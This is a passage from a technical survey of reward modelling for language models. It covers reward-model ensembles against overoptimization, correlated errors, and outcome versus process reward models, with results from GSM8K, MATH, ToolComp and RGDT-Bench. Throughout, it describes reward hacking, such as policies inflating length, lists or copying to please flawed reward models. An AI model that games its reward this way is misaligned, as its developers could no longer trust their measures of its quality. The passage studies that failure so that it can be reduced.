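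Independent, normally distributed noise alone would make the gold score rise more slowly than the proxy score, but never fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the actual fall in the gold score mainly to responses unlike those in the training data. For example, if longer answers are better throughout the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length long after it stops helping. Several reward models trained on the same data could easily learn the same rule.

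The gold model is itself a reward model, and the experiment can't detect faults that the gold model shares with the proxies. It also doesn't measure how far the gold model's judgements differ from what people want.

### Three ways to combine scores

Let $r_1, \dots, r_k$ be the scores that *k* reward models give to one response, and let $\bar r$ be their mean. An ensemble can use the mean itself, the worst case, or the mean minus a multiple of the variance:

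$$R_{\text{mean}} = \bar r = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} r_i \qquad R_{\text{worst}} = \min_i r_i \qquad R_{\text{penalized}} = \bar r - \lambda\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}(r_i - \bar r)^2$$

The worst case and the variance penalty are conservative because both lower a response's score when the members disagree about it. The constant $\lambda$ sets the strength of the variance penalty.

Suppose three reward models score two replies to the nervous speaker. One reply is kind and practical, and the other is a long bulleted list that never mentions the stress. The table shows the list's scores when only model 3 overrates lists and when all three models do. The last column uses $\lambda = 0.5$.

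| Reply | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Mean | Worst case | Mean minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kind, practical reply | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 1.00 | 0.8 | 0.99 |
| List, when one model errs | 0.2 | 0.1 | 3.0 | 1.10 | 0.1 | 0.20 |
| List, when all three err | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.1 | 2.00 | 1.9 | 2.00 |

When only model 3 errs, the worst case and the variance penalty both select the kind reply. The mean narrowly selects the list, because one large error outweighs two correct scores. If model 3 had given the list 2.5 instead of 3.0, the list's mean would have been 0.93, below the kind reply's.

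When all three models are wrong, every method selects the list. The variance penalty doesn't prevent this, because the models' scores for the list vary even less than their scores for the kind reply.

These comparisons assume that the three models use the same scale, but Bradley-Terry training leaves an arbitrary constant in each model's scores for every prompt. The constants don't affect which response has the highest mean. But if model 2 added 5 to both of its scores, the worst-case score would never come from model 2, and the variance would mostly reflect the added constant. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) deals with this by adding a small term to the training loss that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero.

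### Ensembles trained on noisy labels

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) tested all three methods in a version of Gao and colleagues' experiment built from open models. The policy had 1.4 billion parameters, the gold reward model 7 billion and the proxies in the main experiments 44 million. Each ensemble had five members, which were trained on the same data and differed only in their random seed. The seed determined the starting weights of the scalar head and the order of the training examples. One version of the data had 25% of its labels flipped to imitate disagreement among people.

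With best-of-N and up to 12,500 samples per prompt, the ensembles improved the final gold score over the average single reward model by up to about 30%, or up to 75% with flipped labels. There was no overoptimization when the ensemble's scores were combined by taking the worst case or penalizing variance, with or without flipped labels, but taking the mean did lead to overoptimization when labels were flipped.

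Overoptimization was harder to prevent with PPO. Without a KL penalty, the conservative methods reduced it but did not stop it. Adding a small penalty, with a coefficient of 0.01, stopped it without noticeably lowering the gold score. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which considerably limited the policy's improvement.

Disagreement among the members helps explain the difference between the methods. When PPO maximised the mean under noisy labels, the variance of the members' scores grew to about 2.5 times its starting value, but with the variance penalty it grew by only about 20%. Maximising the mean let the policy drift towards responses that some members overrated, and the penalty largely prevented this.

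Ensembles of four reward models did noticeably better than ensembles of three, but adding a fifth usually helped little. Ensembles also helped when the proxy reward models were larger or had more training data, so a developer can combine ensembling with larger models and more data.

### Pretraining seeds and fine-tuning seeds

The reward models in Coste and colleagues' ensembles all started from the same pretrained model. To test whether this limits an ensemble, Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five T5 models at each of three sizes, varying only the random seed within each size. For each of three tasks, they then fine-tuned every pretrained model five times as a reward model, which gave 25 reward models per size. The tasks were summarizing Reddit posts, helpful dialogue and factually consistent news summaries. The first two used human preference labels.

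These reward models had similar accuracy. The 25 largest ones for Reddit summaries averaged 71.4% on held-out pairs, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Yet when two models with different pretraining seeds each picked the best of 16 responses, they picked different ones more than half the time. Models with the same pretraining seed overrated more of the same responses than models with different seeds did.

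The team then built ensembles of five. A larger reward model compared the responses they selected with those of the starting policy. For Reddit summaries, with the 3-billion-parameter reward models and the mean as the combined score, the win rates were:

| Scorer | Win rate over the starting policy (%) |
|---|---|
| Average single reward model | 85.3 |
| Five members with different fine-tuning seeds | 87.3 |
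| Five members with different pretraining seeds | 90.0 |

In reinforcement learning, true reward, as measured by the larger model, sometimes fell while the training score rose. This happened most often with single reward models and least often with ensembles whose members had different pretraining seeds. But the larger model was trained on the same preference data as the ensemble members, so it could share their errors. Evaluating the policies with PaLM 2, a general language model not trained on this data, revealed more reward hacking.

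Some faults appeared in every member:

- Policies trained for helpfulness wrote lists in about half of their responses, although only about 8% of the responses in the preference data had that format.
- Policies trained on summary preferences doubled the length of their summaries and copied longer passages from the source.
- Policies trained for factual consistency wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers, which leaves fewer claims to get wrong.

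The preference data slightly favored copying, and reinforcement learning amplified this into a strong tendency. An ensemble of reward models couldn't prevent this because every member had learned the same preference.

The method of combining scores mattered less in Eisenstein and colleagues' study than in Coste and colleagues'. Taking the mean was usually the best method or close to it, and taking the lowest score was generally worse. The amount of optimization may explain part of the difference for best-of-N, since Eisenstein and colleagues drew at most 64 samples per prompt and Coste and colleagues drew up to 12,500. The random label flips in Coste and colleagues' data may also have favoured conservative methods. Ensembles beat single reward models in both studies, but the results on human preference data give less reason to think that ensembles can eliminate overoptimization.

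### The variance of an averaged error

A short calculation shows why additional members soon stop helping. Suppose that each of *k* reward models makes an error with variance $s^2$, and that any two members' errors have correlation *c*. The variance of the average error adds up *k* variances and $k(k-1)$ covariances:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar e) = \frac{1}{k^2}\Big(k s^2 + k(k-1)\,c\,s^2\Big) = s^2\Big(c + \frac{1-c}{k}\Big)$$

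Adding members shrinks only the second term. With *c* = 0.6 and five members, the variance is 0.68 times a single member's, and adding more cannot bring it below 0.6 times. The standard deviation of the error falls by only 18%. If the five members' errors were independent, the variance would be 0.2 times a single member's and the standard deviation would fall by 55%.

Dividing $s^2$ by this variance gives the number of independent members that would do equally well, $k/(1 + (k-1)c)$. In the example, five members are equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones, and a thousand would be equivalent to less than 1.7.

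*Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) derives the same limit for accuracy. Suppose each member's error in judging the difference between a right and a wrong response is normally distributed, with a standard deviation equal to the true difference. One member is then right 84% of the time. Five members with a correlation of 0.6 are right 89% of the time, and an unlimited number of them 90%. Five independent members would be right 99% of the time.

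Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove a more optimistic result. Under assumptions they call mild, a policy optimized on the average of *n* reward models approaches the ideal reward, with a gap that shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. The gap can vanish only if the models' errors cancel out as *n* grows. Errors that all the models share, such as the bias toward lists, don't cancel, so the theorem justifies averaging to reduce independent noise but doesn't guarantee protection against shared errors.

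### Cheaper ensembles

A full ensemble of five needs five models in memory and five forward passes for every response. *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble* (2024) describes two ways to share most of this work. In the simpler one, all members share one transformer and each has its own scalar head. This needs little more memory and compute than a single reward model, but because every member uses the same hidden state, their errors can differ only slightly.

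In the other version, each member also has a LoRA adapter, a small set of trainable weights added to the shared transformer. The members can then compute different hidden states without needing a full copy of the model for each one. Training only the adapters and scalar heads did not work well, because the underlying transformer had not been trained to predict rewards.

*WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024) averages the weights of several fine-tuned reward models instead of their scores. The resulting single model scores each response in one forward pass. Averaging the weights of two unrelated neural networks would normally produce a useless model. *WARM* relies on the observation that models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model are linearly connected, which means that weights on a straight line between theirs also give a working model. The method therefore needs models with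 the same pretraining, and Eisenstein and colleagues found that such models have more errors in common than models pretrained separately.

In *UMM-RM*, Fu and Xue (2026) train different experts inside one model and then merge them. They copy the feed-forward layers of a language model, which process each token separately, into eight experts. One shared expert processes every token, and a router, a small network that learns which experts suit which tokens, selects two, four or six of the other seven. After training on preference pairs, they take a weighted average of the experts' parameters to turn the model back into an ordinary reward model. The shared expert has a fixed weight of 0.75, and they use 1,000 preference pairs to divide the remaining 0.25 among the others.

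The table gives the costs for TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter language model.

| Method | Training time (hours) | Time to score a batch of 32 (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 1.0 | 382 |
| Ensemble of four | 4.0 | 1,544 |
| Experts without merging | 1.5 | 914 |
| Merged experts | 2.0 | 382 |

GPT-4.1 nano compared policies trained with the merged model against policies trained with the mean of a four-member ensemble. With six selected experts per token, the merged model's policy won 22.0% of the comparisons and lost 17.6%, and the rest were ties. With four experts, it won 11.8% and lost 17.1%. Merging gave roughly the quality of an ordinary ensemble in a quarter of the scoring time. The gold score still fell after its peak, so merging did not eliminate reward hacking.

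The comparison with a single reward model is less informative because that baseline was very weak. On helpfulness pairs, the single TinyLlama reward model was right 44.6% of the time, worse than guessing, while the ensemble mean reached 55.0% and the best merged model 57.6%. Fu and Xue tested no base model larger than 1.5 billion parameters, so merging may work differently with the much larger reward models that developers use now.

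### Choosing members by their errors

Drawing an ensemble's members from different model families, a common way to make it diverse, does not ensure that their errors differ. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a policy learned to solve GSM8K problems with rewards from four language models of the Qwen, Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families. The reward was the average log-probability that they gave to the answer "Yes" when asked about a solution. It was smoother than the reward from a single evaluator, but with long training the policy's accuracy still fell while the reward kept rising. One of the four evaluators was the policy itself, so the panel was not fully independent of it.

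Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, analyse which errors survive averaging. They write the score that member *j* gives to a response *a* to prompt *x* as

$$r_j(x,a) = q(x,a) + b_j(x) + e_j(x,a)$$

Here *q* is the true quality, $b_j$ is an offset that is the same for every response to the prompt, and $e_j$ is an error that depends on the response. Because the offset is the same for every response, only the error can affect which one is selected. Part of that error may be common to all members, and the rest is specific to each one. Averaging shrinks the specific part but leaves the common part unchanged. Disagreement between members reflects only the specific part, so they can agree closely even when their common error is large.

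They also prove that the common error can't be identified from the scores alone. If every response with a list were truly better by some amount, and the members' errors on those responses were smaller by the same amount, the scores would not change. The scores therefore can't show whether lists are good or every member overrates them. Telling these apart requires outside evidence, such as an answer key, or further assumptions about how the errors arise.

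Another result bounds the damage in best-of-N. Let *v* be the variance of the average error, and leave out the prompt offset, which doesn't affect the choice. The expected amount by which the ensemble overrates the response it selects is then at most

$$\sqrt{2\,v \log N}$$

The expected loss in quality, compared with the best of the *N* responses, is at most twice that. Both bounds assume that large errors are no more common than under a normal distribution with variance *v*. For *N* = 16, the bound on overrating is 2.4 standard deviations of a single member's error for one member, and 1.9 for the ensemble of five with a correlation of 0.6. The ensemble's bound reaches 2.4 at about 59 responses.

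The bounds still hold if earlier scores influence which responses come next, provided that the errors remain centred on zero and keep the same spread. Reinforcement learning can break this condition by moving the policy towards responses that all members overrate, so Afrin and Shihab make no claim about unrestricted policy training.

They also measured real reward models and found that four members from three model families were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones, close to the worked example above. This figure may be too low, because they used another reward model to measure true quality. Any error in that measure enters every member's estimated error, which makes the members' errors look more correlated than they are. Using two measures of quality whose errors are unrelated would remove this distortion.

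In a further test, five reward models chose among 32 solutions to each of 120 GSM8K problems, and the choices were checked against the correct answers. The mean selected a correct solution for 10.0% of the problems, compared with 7.5% for the single member that had done best on separate problems. The worst case and the variance penalty both reached 10.8%, only one problem more than the mean, so the choice of formula made no detectable difference. About 37% of the problems had a correct solution among the 32, and the ensemble missed most of these. The policy was very weak, with only 3% of its solutions correct, and the results may not carry over to stronger ones.

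Afrin and Shihab advise choosing ensemble members by their measured errors rather than by how many there are or who developed them. A developer would sample responses from the policy, score them with every candidate reward model and compare the scores with an independent measure of quality. The best ensemble is the one whose average error has the lowest variance. The responses should come from the policy itself because, as the previous section explained, a reward model can be accurate on benchmark responses but unreliable on the policy's.

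Quality is easiest to measure independently in mathematics, where a program can check the answers. For open-ended prompts, Afrin and Shihab tried using two reward models from different families as the independent measure, but the two models' scores had a correlation of −0.21, compared with 0.42 on GSM8K. The errors that an ensemble's members share are therefore hardest to measure on open-ended replies, where they matter most because developers depend most on learned reward models there.

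## Supervising the answer or the steps

An answer key provides an independent measure of quality in mathematics, but it checks only the final answer. A policy can make a mistake along the way and still get the right answer, and when the answer is wrong, the key doesn't show where the mistake is. A developer can instead pay people to check every step, but this costs far more. Two early studies, one on GSM8K in 2022 and one on MATH in 2023, tested whether step-by-step checking produces a better reward model and reached different conclusions.

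### What each label records

Suppose a solution to a problem *x* has steps $s_1, \dots, s_T$. Outcome supervision gives the whole solution one label *z*, which is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Process supervision gives each step a label $c_t$, which is 1 if every step up to and including $s_t$ is correct and 0 from the first error onwards. An outcome reward model (ORM) learns from *z*, and a process reward model (PRM) learns from the step labels.

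Here are both kinds of label for an attempt at the cookie problem with a slip in the second step:

| Step | Outcome label | Process label |
|---|---|---|
| 4 × 2 = 8 dozen | 0 | 1 |
| 8 × 12 = 86 cookies | 0 | 0 |
| 86 ÷ 16 = about 5.4 cookies each | 0 | 0 |

The outcome column has an entry in every row because an ORM can score every step and still learn from outcomes alone. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, built their ORM this way. After each step, it predicts whether the solution will end in the right answer. The correct first step gets the label 0 here, but it gets the label 1 in every solution that goes on to reach 6. If 70% of the sampled solutions that start this way end at 6, the ORM should learn to score the step at about 0.7. After step *t*, the two kinds of model therefore estimate different probabilities:

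$$\text{ORM: } P(z = 1 \mid x, s_1, \dots, s_t) \qquad\qquad \text{PRM: } P(c_t = 1 \mid x, s_1, \dots, s_t)$$

The ORM's estimate predicts whether the final answer will be correct, so it depends on how well the policy completes the solution. Correct first steps on a very hard problem should get a low score from an ORM and a high one from a PRM.

Besides what the label covers, a developer chooses where it comes from, what the model scores and how to use the scores. A program can label solutions by comparing final answers, whereas step labels usually come from people, a stronger model or automatic estimates, which a later section explains. The model may score the whole solution, each step or each token. The developer can use the scores to choose among finished solutions, choose each next step, decide when the policy should decline to answer, or train the policy. The table lists these choices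 for Uesato and colleagues' GSM8K study and for *Let's Verify Step by Step*, the MATH study by Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023).

| Reward model | Label covers | Source of the label | Model scores | Use of the scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K ORM | Final answer | Program | Each step | Choosing solutions, declining to answer, training |
| GSM8K PRM | Steps | People | Each step | The same, and choosing each next step |
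| MATH ORM | Final answer | Program | Each token, but only the last score counts | Choosing solutions |
| MATH PRM | Steps | People | Each step | Choosing solutions |
| Small MATH PRMs | Steps | The large MATH PRM | Each step | Choosing solutions |

### Hard cases for the definitions

Suppose a solver of the cookie problem forgets that each batch holds two dozen and gets 48 cookies, then divides them among 8 people instead of 16. The final answer, 6, is still correct, so the outcome label is 1, while every process label is 0. An ORM therefore learns to give this solution a high score. Real cases can be subtler. One GSM8K problem asks how many face masks a man uses in two days if he changes his mask twice on each of three daily outings. A policy in Uesato and colleagues' study correctly calculated six masks a day, then wrote that "there are 2 days in a day" and doubled the number to get the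 right answer, 12.

A step can also be true but useless, such as the remark that 16 is an even number. Studies differ in how they told annotators to label such steps. Uesato and colleagues asked for the first step that was false or that the solver would have to undo, so a true but useless step counted as correct. Lightman and colleagues gave such steps a third label, neutral. For *ToolComp*, a benchmark for language models that use tools such as web search, Nath, Raja and colleagues (2025) told annotators to mark a step incorrect if it was not a reasonable action towards the answer. Which steps a PRM scores as good depends on which of these instructions its annotators followed.

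How a PRM treats neutral steps hardly matters when it chooses among finished solutions. Lightman and colleagues' PRM solved 78.2% of test problems when neutral steps counted as good and 77.4% when they counted as bad. The treatment matters more when a solution is built one step at a time. In an early phase of their labelling, each solution continued from a step that the labellers had approved, and many solutions got stuck in long runs of reasonable remarks that made little progress. An ideal ORM would give such a remark the same score as the step before it, because the remark doesn't change the chance of reaching the right answer.

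A formal proof checker, such as Lean, accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic and results already established. Its output depends on the steps but is a single label for the whole proof, "accepted" or "rejected", so a reward model trained only on these labels has outcome supervision. In the notation above, the checker guarantees that $z = c_T$. With an ordinary answer key, $z$ can be 1 when $c_T$ is 0, as in the solution with two cancelling errors.

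A proof checker's rejection alone doesn't locate the error. If the checker also reports the first step that fails, and the developer trains on that information, the labels become process labels. They would cover only validity, since a proof checker accepts steps that are valid but useless.

### Grade-school problems

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind measured two kinds of error in a 70-billion-parameter language model. Final-answer error is the share of the 1,319 GSM8K test problems that the model answered incorrectly. Reasoning error is the share of correct answers whose solutions contained at least one wrong step. To measure it, people checked the steps in 200 solutions per method.

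To compare an ORM with a PRM, the team fine-tuned a policy on the human-written solutions in GSM8K and drew 96 solutions from it for each test problem. They then chose an answer by weighted vote, adding up the reward model's scores for the solutions that reached each final answer and taking the answer with the highest total. From the solutions that reached that answer, they returned the one with the highest score. The first three rows of the table show the results for this policy.

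| Policy | Selection | Final-answer error (%) | Reasoning error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on written solutions | Majority voting | 22.3 | 11.4 |
| Fine-tuned on written solutions | ORM | 14.8 | 4.4 |
| Fine-tuned on written solutions | PRM | 14.1 | 3.5 |
| Trained directly on answers | Majority voting | 23.5 | 19.8 |
| Trained directly on answers | ORM | 16.6 | 12.4 |
| Trained on ORM scores | ORM | 13.8 | 5.5 |

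The PRM beat the ORM by about nine test problems on final answers and by two of the 200 solutions on reasoning, so the two reward models were practically equal. Both were much better than majority voting, and they worked about equally well for deciding when not to answer. When the policy declined to answer the 30% of problems with the lowest PRM scores, final-answer error on the rest fell from 14.1% to 2.7%. The ORM gave a similar fivefold reduction.

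The larger difference came from how the team trained the policy. The policy in the fourth and fifth rows was not trained on GSM8K's written solutions, though its prompt included five as examples. The team trained it by repeated rejection sampling, generating 96 solutions to each training problem and keeping every one that reached the right final answer. It got nearly as many answers right as the policy trained on written solutions, but with ORM selection, 12.4% of its right answers contained a wrong step, compared with 4.4% for the other policy. Training on every solution that reaches the right answer also reinforces the bad reasoning in some of them.

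The exact size of this gap is uncertain because the raters often disagreed about subtle errors. If a solution counts as flawed only when both raters marked it, the figures are 2.1% and 0.6%. If one rater's mark is enough, they are 22.8% and 8.3%.

Replacing the answer check with the ORM in training closed most of the gap. For each training problem, the team kept the solution with the highest ORM score instead of every solution with the right answer, and reasoning error fell from 12.4% to 5.5%. This is surprising, since the ORM had learned only from final answers.

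This seems to be because the ORM had learned to check steps. Its predictions matched people's step labels 85% of the time, but matched the outcome labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. The labels themselves explain part of this gap. In the cookie example, the first step is correct but has the outcome label 0 because of a later mistake, which no model could foresee. But the ORM's predictions also matched the step labels more often on the last step alone, where the two kinds of label differ only when the answer is right and the reasoning is wrong. Uesato and colleagues suggest that recognizing a correct step is easier for a model than working out the answer internally.

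They also warn that this may be specific to mathematics, where a wrong step usually spoils the answer. In other tasks, bad behaviour can improve the measured outcome. For example, a chatbot that manipulates its users may raise their reported satisfaction, so training a reward model on satisfaction ratings would not teach it to score manipulation low.

The study is a weak test of what step labels can do, because it had few of them. Annotators labelled 1,560 solutions, or about 10,000 steps, while the ORM was trained on 96 solutions to each of 7,118 problems, nearly 700,000 in all. The team therefore started the PRM from the trained ORM and adjusted it with a very low learning rate, so the PRM keeps most of the ORM's learned behaviour. The PRM also showed no advantage on problems less like its training data. On pre-algebra questions from MATH, final-answer error was 67.7% with the PRM and 65.4%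 with the ORM.

### 800,000 step labels on MATH

Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI collected about 80 times as many step labels. A version of GPT-4 generated the solutions, one step per line, and people labelled 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions to 12,000 MATH problems. OpenAI released the labels as PRM800K. The problems include 4,500 from the MATH test set, which left 500 test problems for evaluation.

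The labellers saw the correct final answer but no reference solution, and in the main phase they stopped at the first wrong step. This keeps the comparison with outcome supervision simple, because both kinds of label show whether a solution is correct, and step labels add only the location of the first mistake in an incorrect one. It also keeps the labelling work comparable, because without an answer key, a person has to find a mistake to show that a solution is wrong.

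To choose among solutions, the PRM needs one score for each. Lightman and colleagues multiplied the step scores:

$$\text{score} = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p_t$$

Here $p_t$ is the PRM's probability that step *t* is correct. Since the labels stop at the first error, the PRM is trained mostly on steps that follow only correct ones. Each $p_t$ therefore approximates the probability that a step is correct given that the earlier ones are, and the product approximates the probability that the whole solution is correct. The product slightly penalizes longer solutions. Ten steps at 0.98 each give a score of 0.82, and twenty give 0.67. Using the lowest step score instead avoids this, but it solved 77.6% of the problems, about the same as the product's 78.2%.

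The 78.2% result came from choosing among 1,860 solutions per problem. The ORM did only slightly better than majority voting. The PRM did much better than both, and its lead grew with the number of solutions. On the easiest fifth of the problems, the ORM's accuracy fell slightly as it chose among more solutions, a mild case of overoptimization, but the PRM's did not.

The PRM could find correct solutions that voting would miss. One problem is to simplify tan 100° + 4 sin 100°. Only about 0.1% of the solutions reached the right answer, $-\sqrt{3}$, and the PRM ranked one of those first. But it could also miss a plausible mistake. In another problem, Alice moves a random ball from her bag of five colors to Bob's identical bag, and Bob moves a random ball back. The PRM accepted a solution that counted five ways for the two bags to end up the same, one for each color. There are ten, because Bob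 has two balls of the color Alice moved and can return either one.

The ORM and the PRM in this comparison were trained on different solutions, so the gap between them could reflect the choice of solutions as well as the kind of label. To get the most from the labellers' time, the team mainly showed them solutions with wrong answers that the current PRM had scored highly, and only 14% of the labelled solutions reached the correct answer. An ORM trained on such a lopsided set would have been at a disadvantage, so the team trained it on 100 random solutions per problem instead. That set was about ten times as large, but its examples were easier and less informative than the PRM's.

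### The same solutions with different labels

To remove this flaw, Lightman and colleagues ran a smaller experiment, with models that had used about 200 times less computation in pretraining. Human labels for it would have cost too much, so the large PRM served as the labeller. The team sampled up to 200 solutions per problem and trained reward models on identical sets of solutions with three kinds of label:

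- step labels from the large PRM, up to the first error
- one label per solution from the large PRM, which counted a solution as correct only if it found no wrong step
- one label per solution from a check of the final answer

The second kind of label works much like a proof checker's verdict, except that the large PRM can be wrong. Comparing the three kinds separates two possible benefits of process supervision. The second kind, unlike the third, doesn't reward right answers with wrong reasoning, and the first kind also gives the location of the error.

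When choosing among 500 solutions, the models trained on step labels did best at every training set size, and the large PRM's verdicts on whole solutions were noticeably better labels than answer checks. Step labels therefore have an advantage beyond filtering out correct answers reached through faulty reasoning.

The likely reason is that an ORM must infer which step made a solution wrong, and on a hard problem the outcome label provides little information. If a policy fails on a problem 95% of the time, labeling one more solution wrong provides only $-\log_2 0.95$, or about 0.07 bits. If the first error is equally likely to be in any of ten steps, its location provides another $\log_2 10$, or about 3.3 bits.

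The experiment is a good test of what step labels add, but less so when the labels come from humans. The large PRM labels unusually consistently, and the smaller models learned to imitate it. Step labels let them copy more of its scoring behaviour, including what it had learned from 800,000 human labels.

The same setup allowed a test of active learning, in which a model chooses the examples that people should label. A small PRM scored 1,000 solutions per problem. Of the solutions picked for labelling, 80% were the highest-scoring ones with wrong answers, and the other 20% were the highest-scoring of the rest. A wrong solution with a high score is informative because the PRM must have misjudged at least one of its steps. Judging by the slopes of the fitted lines, a label on a chosen solution was about 2.6 times as useful as a label on a random one.

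The 2.6-fold gain applies to a single round of selection. When the team retrained the selecting model between rounds, training became unstable and the results did not improve. The team collected PRM800K over ten such rounds, so how much the dataset benefited from active learning is unknown.

### Recent exams

MATH problems circulate online, and some may have been in GPT-4's training data. Lightman and colleagues therefore also tested the large reward models on science and mathematics exams released after the pretraining data was compiled. They used AP exams, which are for US high-school students taking college-level courses, and the AMC, a mathematics competition. Each method chose among 100 solutions per question.

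| Exam | Questions | Majority voting (%) | ORM (%) | PRM (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 45 | 80.0 | 68.9 | 86.7 |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 71.7 | 68.9 | 80.0 |
| AP Physics | 45 | 82.2 | 77.8 | 86.7 |
| AMC 10 and 12 | 84 | 32.8 | 49.1 | 53.2 |
| All | 234 | 61.3 | 63.8 | 72.9 |

The overall gap between the PRM and the ORM is about 21 questions. The ORM beat voting only on the AMC, whose problems are the most like those in MATH, and the PRM led it there by just four points. On the AP exams, which are further from the training problems, the ORM did worse than voting, which uses no reward model, while the PRM still did better. Each exam has few questions, but the pattern suggests that what the PRM learned about checking steps transfers to new subjects better than what the ORM learned.

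### Why the two studies differ

Lightman and colleagues used a stronger language model, harder problems and far more step labels than Uesato and colleagues. They attribute the different results mainly to the number of labels. In their small-scale experiment, a little process supervision performed about as well as a lot of outcome supervision, which is roughly the comparison Uesato and colleagues made on GSM8K. Step labels did better when both methods were trained on the same solutions. The stronger language model was probably not decisive, since the small models benefited from step labels too.

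Other design differences would also have hidden a PRM's advantage on GSM8K. The PRM's training started from the ORM. The weighted vote depended largely on how many solutions reached each answer, which is the same for both reward models. The vote also used 96 solutions, whereas on MATH the gap between the reward models was largest with many more. GSM8K solutions are also short, so an ORM has fewer steps in which to locate the error.

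Neither study varied problem difficulty and the number of step labels separately, so the effect of each remains unclear. The results are compatible, though. On short arithmetic problems, an ORM can learn to check steps from answer labels alone if it has plenty of them. On longer and harder problems it learns this less well, and step labels compensate.

The studies also give different impressions of which method needs less data. Uesato and colleagues stress that an outcome label takes only a few tokens per problem, while a written solution takes hundreds. Lightman and colleagues describe Uesato's study as evidence that process supervision needs less data, because the PRM used far fewer labelled solutions. Both are true, but the number of labelled solutions is a poor guide to cost, because a developer with an answer key can label a million of them for almost nothing.

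### Using tools

A solution can also be a series of tool calls. In Nath and colleagues' *ToolComp*, a policy answers questions using tools such as a search engine, a calculator or a weather service. Each step consists of a thought, a tool call and the tool's output. The benchmark has 485 questions, and about 85% of them take at least three calls.

The team trained an ORM and a PRM from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. GPT-4o reviewed that same model's attempts at thousands of questions outside *ToolComp* and corrected the steps it judged wrong. The PRM learned to prefer each corrected step to the original, and the ORM learned to prefer the whole corrected attempt to the whole original. Each reward model then chose among 30 attempts at each *ToolComp* question.

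When Llama 3.1 8B Instruct generated the attempts, the PRM's choice was right for 42.7% of the questions and the ORM's for 23.9%. When the attempts came from a version of the model fine-tuned on the corrected attempts, the PRM reached 60.3%, about 11 points above the ORM. The PRM's lead was largest on the questions that took nine or more calls.

The second result depends heavily on how the team combined the step scores.

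| Score for the whole attempt | Right choices (%) |
|---|---|
| Highest step score | 60.3 |
| Average step score | 25.7 |
| Lowest step score | 23.7 |
| Product of step scores | 23.1 |

If attempts had been scored by the product of their step scores, the rule that worked best on MATH, the same PRM would have been far worse than the ORM. Nath and colleagues explain that the lowest score and the average penalize every wrong step, even if the policy later recovers from it. A failed search does no harm if the next one succeeds, whereas an arithmetic mistake usually makes everything after it wrong. The product also favors short attempts. Another possible cause is that the PRM was trained only on steps that GPT-4o had corrected, so its scores for steps that needed no correction may be unreliable. Under the product or the lowest score, one low step score is enough to give the whole attempt a low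 score.

The highest step score tended to come late in an attempt, so the result of this rule depends largely on the steps that lead to the answer. That makes it closer to an outcome score than the word "process" suggests. The team also compared the rules on the benchmark itself, which probably overstates the best rule's performance.

Finer labels did not help either. Scoring the thought, the tool call and its input separately lowered the result from 60.3% to 49.5%, about the same as the ORM's. Leaving out the tool's reply as well lowered it further, to 45.7%.

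*ToolComp* compares labels on steps with labels on whole attempts, both from the same critic, GPT-4o. This is not a clean comparison of process and outcome supervision as defined above, because the ORM's labels came from GPT-4o's corrections and not from a check of final answers. An original attempt could therefore be labeled worse than its corrected version even if its answer was right.

### Decisions under written rules

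A decision that applies written rules to a case can be correct for the wrong reason. For example, an insurer may reject a claim by citing a missed deadline that it had waived, when the real ground is that the policy doesn't cover the loss. *RGDT-Bench* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) collected 86,784 responses from six language models to tasks about policies, contracts, regulations and basketball transactions. GPT-5.6 Sol extracted each response's grounds for its decision, and a program compared them with a list of the grounds that the decision required.

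On average, 40.2% of the correct decisions had incomplete grounds, ranging from 24.8% to 76.7% across the six models. This is much higher than the reasoning error on GSM8K, but the standard is stricter because a response fails if it omits a required ground, even if everything it states is true. Poor reasoning is also more likely to reach the right decision by luck when a task has only a few possible decisions.

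Zhao and colleagues then trained matched reward models from Qwen3.5-9B. One was trained on whether the decision was correct and another on whether the grounds were complete, and both used the same responses, inputs and weighting of examples. A third was given only the prompt and the decision. All of them give one score per response, so the model trained on the grounds is not a PRM, although its label judges the reasoning. Its counterpart is an ORM that scores every step but is trained only on outcomes.

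The first column of results in the table covers only responses with correct decisions. It shows AUROC, which is how often a response with complete grounds scored higher than one with incomplete grounds. Guessing gives 50%. The other columns show how often the highest-scoring of 16 responses had both complete grounds and a correct decision.

| Training label and input | AUROC for grounds (%) | Complete grounds, best of 16 (%) | Correct decision, best of 16 (%) |
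|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decision, without the reasoning | 51.9 | 56.3 | 80.8 |
| Correct decision, with the reasoning | 58.9 | 59.5 | 82.0 |
| Complete grounds, with the reasoning | 69.2 | 60.7 | 82.5 |

Labelling the grounds made the reward model much better at distinguishing well-justified decisions from badly justified ones. None of 17 existing judges and reward models scored above 57.7% on the same test. The ORM given the reasoning reached only 58.9%, which supports Uesato and colleagues' warning that, outside mathematics, an ORM may not learn to check the reasoning.

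The gains in choosing responses were small. Picking one of the 16 responses at random gives complete grounds 51.0% of the time and a correct decision 72.6% of the time. The ORM achieved most of the other model's improvement over this baseline. In groups with both correct and incorrect decisions, training on the grounds raised accuracy by 1.7 points, less than the typical variation between training runs.

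The AUROC may overstate the advantage, because the same automatic procedure labelled the training and test responses. Human reviewers checked 360 of these responses and agreed with the procedure's label on 84% of them. The procedure had marked about a fifth of the responses that the reviewers considered complete as incomplete. A reward model trained on these labels can learn their systematic errors and score higher on the test by repeating them.

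## Testing process reward models

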